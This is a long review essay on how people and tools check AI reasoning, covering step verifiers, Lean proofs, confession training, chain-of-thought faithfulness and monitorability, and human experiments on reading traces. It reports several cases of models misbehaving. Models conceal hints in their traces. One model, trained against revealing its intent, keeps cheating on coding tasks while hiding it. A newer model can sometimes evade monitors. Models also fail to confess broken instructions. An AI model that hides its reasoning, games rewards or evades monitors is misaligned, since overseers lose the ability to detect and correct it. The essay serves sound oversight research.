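The averages do not show which kind of mistake was more common. The table is based on the assumption that missed errors were, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct. Approval from such a verifier is weak evidence that a step is right. GPT-5 does much better, but if only one step in 100 were wrong, it would raise about seven false alarms for each error it caught. It was also worse at finding the first error, with a balanced accuracy of 70.6%.

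Those models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Even so, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found that none of the 20 models they tested agreed with expert graders as closely as the experts agreed with each other. They planted errors in solutions to six Olympiad problems and had two experts mark the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Some apparent verifier errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about how much a gap in a proof matters.

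An overseer might accept an imperfect verifier if it can pick out the answers that are safe to use. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested this with open-weight models on 100 graduate-level science questions. One model answered, another rewrote the answer as separate steps with a justification for each, and further models judged the steps. The system then either certified the answer or declined to. In the strongest version, 87.6% of the certified answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the original answers, but the system certified only 35% of attempts.

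Gupta and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did nearly as well. They sampled eight answers to each question, which used about as much generated text as checking steps, and kept the questions on which the samples agreed most. This gave 82.9% precision on 35 of the 100 questions. Precision was 4.8 points higher with step checking, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the study doesn't show that checking steps selects better answers than voting does.

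The certified reasoning was also weaker than the certified answers. Outside models, which did not have the answer key, accepted only 61–68% of the certified chains. In 25 of 105 cases, the answer was right but the auditor that reviewed all the chains rejected the reasoning. No human expert judged the chains, so some of those rejections may be the auditor's errors.

The most useful result for an overseer may be that answers were right 96% of the time when the system certified a chain of reasoning without adding a premise, but 78% of the time when it first had to record an extra one, such as a convention about units. The two groups contained different questions, so the added premises may not have caused the difference, but they are a sensible place to start reading.

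### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, again with grade-school mathematics. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, predicts whether they are correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In its "sneaky" role, it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the process.

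Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to follow. Over successive rounds of the game, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier to check, both for the small model and for people with limited time. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

The small model checks whether the whole solution is convincing, so it may accept a wrong solution of a kind that the sneaky prover never produced. The sneaky role also produces a model that is good at writing persuasive errors, and people got worse at spotting the mistakes in its solutions as the game went on.

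A developer can try to avoid the legibility tax by leaving the solver unchanged and having a separate model do the rewriting, as in the system that Gupta and colleagues tested. Rewriting was a weak point in that system. In a diagnostic run of a weaker version on 100 problems, 88 cases finished, and in 52 of those the rewriting model never produced a valid set of steps for the judges to read. The system recorded these cases as declined, so an overseer could easily have mistaken a formatting failure for an objection to the reasoning.

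### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a checker can be far stricter. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because if the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from those axioms, unless the kernel has a fault or someone has added an extra assumption.

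Somebody still has to read the statement that was proved. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent proves in Lean that its software never pays the same invoice number twice. Even if the proof is flawless, the software could pay a supplier £4,200 twice for one invoice recorded as both "INV-0412" and "412", because those are different numbers. The vendor should have proved that the software never pays the same debt twice. Mathematicians can make similar mistakes, because a familiar formula may not mean what they intended in Lean. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0.

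Without a formal proof, experts have to do the checking. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback suggested that at least five were likely correct, but experts judged another to be wrong, though OpenAI had been confident in it. OpenAI supplied a formal proof in Lean for every result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August.

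On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results still depended on readers to check them.

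OpenAI withdrew three preprints within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, so errors in the collection were not independent. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

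Lean is designed to catch errors like this one, because a step with the wrong sign would not compile. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that people found in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about those without a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

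A Lean proof also does not show that the paper accompanying it is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written proof and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In that case, the theorem is probably safe, but the computer never checked the argument in the paper.

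The kernel also can't check whether a proof properly credits earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used earlier ideas without properly citing them. A proof that passes the kernel can still be hard to understand. One mathematician described some of the 722 manuscripts as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

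Outside mathematics and software, much of what an overseer needs to know can't be formalised. For example, a proof can show that the agent's matching rule never approves two payments for the same order line, but not that the goods arrived.

### Models that report their own failures

If no outside checker is available, a developer can train the model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) tests this on a version of GPT-5. After its answer, the model writes a separate report on which instructions it had to follow, whether it followed them and where it was unsure. A grader rewards the report only for honesty. This doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut.

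Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all runs on average. The total includes runs in which the model behaved properly, so the chance that a given failure goes unreported is higher. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

The method works against concealment, such as when the agent reports "no exceptions" after it has detected the duplicate. It can't do much about errors the model doesn't recognise. An agent that treats "0412" and "412" as separate debts won't confess to missing a duplicate, and OpenAI's researchers found that many missing confessions involved unrecognised errors like this.

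Earlier evidence also suggests that models are poor judges of their own work. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, February 2025) tested models on 1,236 long reasoning traces that human annotators had marked for errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. In many passages of the traces, a model stopped to reconsider, but about two thirds of those passages were useless. The phrase "wait, let me double-check" in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model checked anything effectively. Current models may do better, but a model that checks its own work is as likely to miss a systematic defect as a copy of it would be.

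### Whether the trace is a true history

All these methods test whether a piece of text is correct, or a good argument for an answer. They don't test whether the text is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. A mathematician may guess a theorem from an analogy and find a proof a month later. The proof is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it isn't how she came to believe it. A faithful trace can also contain a bad argument. For example, the invoice agent might write "different numbers, treat as separate invoices" and pay twice for that reason.

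The manager needs the argument when she decides whether to approve a payment, and the history when she wants to know what caused an error and whether it will recur.

Researchers test faithfulness mainly with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

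Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One hint was to arrange the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint. The models usually gave other plausible reasons for the answer.

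Those models did not have the long traces of later reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two models that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. Others gave the model information it was apparently not supposed to have. When the models used a hint, Claude disclosed this 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training on final answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

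These rates limit what an overseer can infer from a trace that mentions no improper influence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that something improper influenced an answer, and the model discloses such influences 25% of the time. She can be fairly sure of the influence if the trace mentions it, but if it doesn't, the probability only falls to about 43% (0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5)).

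However, hint experiments may make traces look less useful than they are, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with clues so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The models then almost always showed the clue in their traces. Traces are apparently most informative about work that the model can't do without them. A model can misread a digit or treat two invoice numbers as different without written reasoning, so a trace could easily omit the invoice errors.

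A more direct test is to change the reasoning and look at the effect. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score based partly on whether changing pivotal steps also changes the answer. The vendor could try this on the disputed batch by replacing the line about separate invoices with "same invoice, pay once" and letting the agent continue. If the agent still pays twice, the original line was probably not the cause.

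### Whether a monitor can use it

An overseer may not need a complete history if she can predict or detect bad behaviour from the trace, a property that researchers call monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), written by about 40 researchers from several companies and institutes and published in July 2025, argues for preserving this property. It contends that on hard tasks a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so a plan to misbehave will often appear there. It also warns that monitorability is fragile, because developers might train models in ways that reward innocent-looking traces, or adopt designs in which more of the reasoning never becomes text. Several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, as Gizmodo noted when the company reported problems with its own model a year later.

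OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reported the first broad measurements, which were encouraging. Monitors given the reasoning trace did considerably better than monitors given only actions and final outputs, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. The researchers found no substantial loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, at the scale then in use.

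The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs don't fully explain the drop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over its reasoning trace than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Under adversarial testing, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

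OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The count would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved just as often and the monitors caught 40% of cases instead of 80%. To the extent that the flags depended on reading traces, the fall in monitorability makes them harder to interpret. Evidence from the model's actions, such as which files it changed or which accounts it opened, does not have this weakness.

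Some critics were more worried about where Astra's design might lead. The model reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

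OpenAI replies that it doesn't rely on traces alone. It regards alignment (the model's own tendency to behave well) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It also accepts that the results show a need for auditing techniques that don't depend only on the trace. During training, it keeps automated graders from seeing the trace so that the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good.

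*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) provides evidence for that last precaution. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. Astra's results suggest that keeping graders away from the trace is not enough to keep the model's reasoning monitorable, although they don't show that the precaution is useless.

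The precaution conflicts with process supervision, which grades a model's reasoning steps. A developer can largely avoid the conflict by having the model reason in a trace that no grader sees, then write a separate argument for its answer, which graders can mark as strictly as they like. Similarly, the manager could ask the agent for a short justification of each payment that names the invoice, the order line and the delivery note. A fixed rule could then check whether an earlier payment had cited the same delivery note. That check would have stopped the second £4,200 payment whether or not the justification gave the agent's real reason for making it.

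## Experiments in which people check an AI's reasoning

The accounts manager will probably read the agent's reasoning herself, at least after something has gone wrong. Recent experiments that put people in her position have results that seem to conflict on how well she would do. Participants in one experiment noticed more than nine in ten of the mistakes in a model's reasoning, while participants in another accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though they could see the full trace.

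### Finding a planted mistake

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. They gave GPT-5 short problems in arithmetic, logic and factual lookup, and kept 27 that it solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 reasoning traces for 9 of these problems.

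The plainest format was a step-by-step trace. In Plan-and-Solve, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In Least-to-Most, it split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order. In Buffer of Thoughts, it filled in a template drawn from earlier solutions. The other two formats were a direct answer and a set of sampled solutions with a majority vote.

The 50 participants were students who had heard about the study in class. Each looked for errors in one problem, which they saw in all six formats in random order. For every trace, they picked the faulty step, "no error" or "I cannot determine".

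| Format | Flawed traces noticed | Right step found, when a participant named one | False alarms on sound traces | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
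| Sampled solutions with a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |

Participants noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, but the format mattered more for finding the error. The 95.5% for plain traces excludes the two people who didn't notice the error. Counting them, 21 of 24 people found the step with the error, compared with 12 of 24 for Plan-and-Solve.

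Lim and colleagues publish no significance tests, but their counts allow a rough one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 0.004 that chance alone would produce a gap in localisation as large as the one between plain traces and Plan-and-Solve. That is fairly strong evidence, although this is one of 15 possible comparisons among the six formats. For false alarms, the probability is about 0.42 and the difference is only three people, so it may well be noise.

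The paper offers limited evidence for its claim that people prefer the formats that help them least. Plan-and-Solve beat the plain trace by only two votes out of 50, and participants located errors well in Least-to-Most, the format they chose as best for that task.

It isn't clear why a plan would make an error harder to locate. One possibility, which the experiment did not test, is that readers may miss a mistake in the plan, notice it only when the model repeats it while carrying out the plan, and flag the later step.

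Finding the faulty step was also easier than saying what was wrong with it. Across all formats, participants found the right step 109 times but named the right type of error only 43 times. With Plan-and-Solve, none of the 12 who found the step identified the type of error correctly. That is a problem for an overseer like the accounts manager, who reads the trace to learn what kind of error occurred.

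On separate problems, participants picked the step they thought contributed most to the answer, and they agreed with each other only a little more often than chance. Their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two clerks reading the same trace might therefore focus on different parts of it.

These were easy conditions for finding errors. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and each flawed one contained a single error that the researchers had checked by hand. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could reveal the mistake in a flawed one. The random order spread this advantage across the formats, but the repetition probably raised detection in all of them. Only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts also had errors planted in factual questions, so their scores aren't strictly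 comparable with the rest.

### Judging answers that the reader cannot check

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates online and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. They deliberately chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

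Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer, the second also saw the raw reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read an argument for the answer, which another model had written afterwards. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

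| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected (derived) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 42% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% | 40.9% |

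The derived column follows from the two before it. Because half of the answers were right, overall accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers rejected is therefore twice the accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted. For the raw trace, this is 2 × 60.4 − 76.0, or 44.8%. (Another table in the paper differs by about a point and puts the figure at 46% both with the raw trace and with the answer alone.)

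Palod and colleagues found that showing people the raw trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2 points at most. For raw traces, these figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. A purely persuasive text would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

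Another way to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones is to subtract the share of wrong answers they accepted from the share of right answers they accepted. The difference was about 8 points when people saw only the answer, and 21 points when they saw either the raw trace or arguments on both sides. These last two groups did equally well by this measure, although only the arguments on both sides are described in the abstract as helping. People who read those arguments were less likely than those who read the raw trace to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

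The paper's measure of false trust, in the last column, supports the same conclusion. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues nevertheless claim in their introduction that traces significantly increased false trust compared with that group. They attribute the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge. That is plausible, but they recruited every group in the same way and assigned people at random, so the explanation doesn't support their claim.

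The criticism applies better to the one-sided arguments. These made people more willing to accept right answers, but people who saw them also accepted wrong answers most often, 58% of the time. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high as with arguments on both sides, a statistically significant difference. Participants also rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them without using the original reasoning.

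All these differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 200 judgements. The group shown two-sided arguments rejected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than the group shown the raw trace, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.14). It was also more accurate than the group shown only the answer. That difference was significant in the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.03), but a simple 95% interval for it runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points. No group scored much above 60%, where random guessing would score 50%.

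If the rates are right and half of 100 answers are wrong, switching from raw traces to two-sided arguments prevents about four wrong acceptances and causes about four extra rejections of right answers. The switch is then worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, the switch causes about 99 extra rejections of right answers for each wrong acceptance it prevents, so accepting a wrong answer has to do far more harm than having to check a right one again.

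The counterarguments may be less useful than the result suggests. In the example the paper prints, the model's answer to a calculus problem is correct, and the counterargument lists mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. The list might make a reader more careful, but it doesn't identify a fault. Still, a vague warning would normally make people reject more answers of every kind, whereas participants who read both sides accepted more of the correct answers than those who saw only the answer.

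Participants found the raw trace helpful in 56.5% of cases. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. The paper's figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. A trace that readers find unhelpful is therefore a weak sign that the answer is wrong, but a helpful rating gives hardly any reason to trust the answer.

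### Whether the reader can redo the step

In the experiment with plain traces, the students flagged 92% of flawed traces and 8% of sound ones. In the experiment with raw traces, the high-school graduates rejected 45% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones. The studies differed in many ways, but the most important difference is probably that the students could redo the disputed step. A reader can check "12 × 7 = 74" by doing the multiplication, but often has to trust the model when it claims that a certain integral is zero by symmetry.

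In a paper on AI-assisted decisions, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024) argued that an explanation helps only when it lets the user verify the answer, according to a summary by Lim and colleagues. For example, an explanation that traces a route to a maze's exit is useful because anyone can follow the route and see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation of the model's method may be true, but the user still has to guess whether the method worked this time.

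Palod and colleagues conclude from the same argument that people who can already solve the problem don't need the explanation either, because they can compare the AI's answer with their own. On this view, an explanation matters most for people who can't easily produce an answer but can check one.

Their results partly fit this. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 64% with the raw trace. When they said they could not solve the problem, the figures were 47% and 59%. Participants sorted themselves into these groups, and the first group was probably small, so the drop from 80% to 64% may be due to chance. On a strict reading of Fok and Weld, the trace should not have helped participants who could not solve the problem. Perhaps they could follow a few of its steps or notice signs of uncertainty in it.

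Earlier experiments with AI advice point to the same difference. According to the review by Palod and colleagues, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same for language models' explanations, but they also found that sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Readers can look up a source, and they can notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject.

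People who can check an AI's answer do so only when the effort is low enough, according to a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues that Lim and colleagues cite.

Suppose one in 1,400 of the invoice agent's payments is a £4,200 duplicate, and a check catches 92% of duplicates, the rate at which the students noticed errors in plain traces. Each check then saves an average of £2.76 (£4,200 × 0.92 / 1,400), so checking every payment is worthwhile if a check costs less than that, as a £1 check would. Making checks cheaper can therefore lead a sensible overseer to check more, even if her trust in the agent stays the same.

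A trace can reduce the work of checking if it shows the reader what to compare. The line "Checked for duplicates and found none" saves the manager no work, because she would have to search the ledger again. She can check "0412 and 412 are different numbers, treat as separate invoices" in a few seconds when the two invoices are next to it on the screen. If the agent instead explained that a foreign supplier's invoice was exempt from tax under a treaty, she would be in the same position as the high-school graduates.

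### Tools that aim to make checking easier

Raw traces from reasoning models are mentally demanding to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of text that accompanied answers to questions about dates, with 25 people rating each kind. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for summaries of those traces and 2.31 for short traces that a program built from the relevant facts. People also rated the raw traces hardest to follow.

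These ratings measure how much effort the reading took, and nobody in the study had to find an error. Easier reading did not improve judgement in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. People with summaries judged 56% of answers correctly, compared with 60% for people with the raw trace, a difference within the margin of error. Still, it is possible that a summary saves reading time by leaving out details that a reader would need to check.

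A better tool might keep the whole trace and direct the reader's attention. *When the Chain Breaks* presents such a system, ReasonDiag, for traces of several dozen to more than a hundred steps. Its developers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who had to find errors in an example trace. Several called it too long and repetitive, and several could not connect a conclusion to its premises, especially where the model had gone back and corrected itself. Their search methods also differed, with one starting from the model's plan and another looking for passages where the model repeated itself.

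ReasonDiag divides a trace into sentences, picks out those that make checkable claims, and uses a language model to link each claim to the earlier ones it depends on. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims. For logical steps, it translates the sentences into formal statements and passes them to a solver, a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. The user sees a diagram of the links, with suspect steps marked, and can open the original text and the evidence.

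The paper's example shows why the system needs both tests. A model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that the launch was in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows correctly from what the model wrote, so the solver finds no error. The web search shows that the date is false, and the links show that the final answer depends on it. The tool would need to check a false statement in the agent's trace about which invoices had arrived in the same way, but it would have to search the company's records instead of the web.

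The tool marks a claim as a factual error whenever the evidence is missing or contradictory. The developers chose this rule so that few errors escape, but it also produces false alarms that the user has to investigate. The links are also imperfect, because the developers borrowed a method that found about 90% of the premises in earlier tests. They interviewed 16 people and report that the tool helped participants understand traces and find the causes of errors better than plain text did.

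In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) found with a simpler tool that favourable opinions are weak evidence that a tool improves judgement. In his format, each reasoning step states its goal, premises and result, so that a reader can check it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier ones it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can write a correction at that step, and the model redoes only the later steps.

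Schröppel tested this on grade-school word problems with 80 people, of whom 37 used the new format and 43 read ordinary traces. Each person judged four answers, two of them wrong, and wrote corrections where they saw a mistake. The mistakes were ones Llama 3.3-70B had actually made.

| Measure | New format | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who recognised at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
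| Wrong answers corrected, among those participants | 36% | 60% |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |

People found the new format easier and more useful, and both differences were significant. Their judgement and corrections were, if anything, worse, but not significantly so. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure. Spelling out the context in every step can make each step easier to check by itself, but it also made the model's output about three times as long, roughly 1,090 tokens instead of 345.

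Trust was about 6 out of 7 in both groups, although half of the first answers were wrong. Most people who used the new format noticed neither of the two errors, and an error can change an overseer's trust only if she notices it.

These results also fit poorly with the verifiability argument. Adults can generally redo grade-school arithmetic, and participants could earn a bonus, yet they did only slightly better than the high-school graduates did on the engineering entrance examination. The most likely explanation is the kind of error the model makes. This model gets about one in twenty of these problems wrong, and those may be the ones whose wording also misleads people. If so, a reader who redoes the calculation will repeat the model's mistake. An error planted in a clearly worded problem is easier to see, which suggests that the 92% detection rate among the students overestimates how often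 people would catch mistakes that models make on their own.

### Long logs, experts and rare errors

In all three experiments on detecting errors, mistakes were far more common than they would be in a useful system's work. In two, half of the answers were wrong, and in the third, 173 of the 400 traces the students judged contained an error. Participants also knew that their job was to look for mistakes. By contrast, the invoice manager had seen about 1,400 payments without a known problem, which gave her little reason to study the next one closely.

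As with the automated verifiers, false alarms matter much more when errors are rare. If one trace in 100 were flawed and readers performed as the students did, they would raise about eight false alarms for each real error they noticed with plain traces, and about 20 with Plan-and-Solve. These estimates rest on small counts, so the true numbers could be quite different, but even a careful reader would spend most of her follow-up time on traces without errors.

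Length has a similar effect. The students' false alarm rate of 7.7% applied to traces of about four steps. If a 50-step log is like 13 such traces, with the same chance of a false alarm in each, a reader will wrongly flag something in about 65% of error-free logs. An agent that works for several hours can leave a far longer record, including commands, files and messages, and an error near the beginning may become visible only much later. None of these experiments used such a record, so little is known about how well people can check one.

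The participants also differed from many real overseers. They were students, high-school graduates and members of the public. The nine people surveyed for ReasonDiag had experience with reasoning models, but not necessarily with the subject of the trace. An experienced bookkeeper would know which suppliers tend to send the same invoice twice, and might need only the two invoice numbers to see the problem. But a fluent trace could also distract an expert, as it may have distracted the participants who knew the answer.

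A real overseer can usually also consult something other than the trace. The manager can search the ledger, call the supplier or give the trace to another model. The high-school graduates could not look anything up or ask the model a question, and Schröppel excluded people who repeatedly copied text out of the task, to prevent them from using outside tools. These experiments therefore measure what people can learn from reading, which may be only a small part of a good check.

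The effect of fatigue is hardest to infer from such short studies. In the sessions with the examination problems, participants spent about 20 minutes on eight answers, or two and a half minutes each. At that pace, reading the agent's reasoning for 1,400 invoices would take about 58 hours. No participant in these studies had to read for that long, and few people could do so attentively in search of a single duplicate.

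## Experiments on how one error changes trust and further use

Experiments on how people respond to a machine's errors appear to contradict each other. In some, people stop using an accurate algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes, while in others they keep following an adviser that has been wrong every time.

The results conflict partly because researchers measured different things. Some asked people how much they trusted a system, while others recorded whether people accepted its next answer or chose to keep using it.

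### Choosing a worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports the best-known evidence for algorithm aversion, from five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first study, participants played an admissions officer. For each of a series of real business students, they saw eight facts and predicted how well the student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of data.

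The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten students.

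The model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, including those who had also seen their own. Three later studies repeated the comparison. In two of them, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and in another they chose between the model and a different participant. (The remaining study showed everyone both sets of results and varied the payment rule.)

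The significance tests that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply a maximum size for each effect. The last column below shows how much less often people chose the model after seeing both forecasters perform than when they had not seen the model perform.

| Study | Task | Alternative to the model | How much larger the human's average error was | Drop in share choosing the model (derived, at most) |
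|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | Oneself | 21% | 41 points |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Oneself | 96% | 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Oneself | 93% | 16 points |
| 4 | Business students | Another participant | 21% | 24 points |

The effect was smallest in the airline task, where the model's advantage was greatest. This suggests people took some account of how good the model was, though the airline studies also recruited from a different population and paid participants for only one forecast. The researchers ran Study 3b as a larger replication of 3a because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. They found the effect again, but it was modest. Among participants in 3b who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

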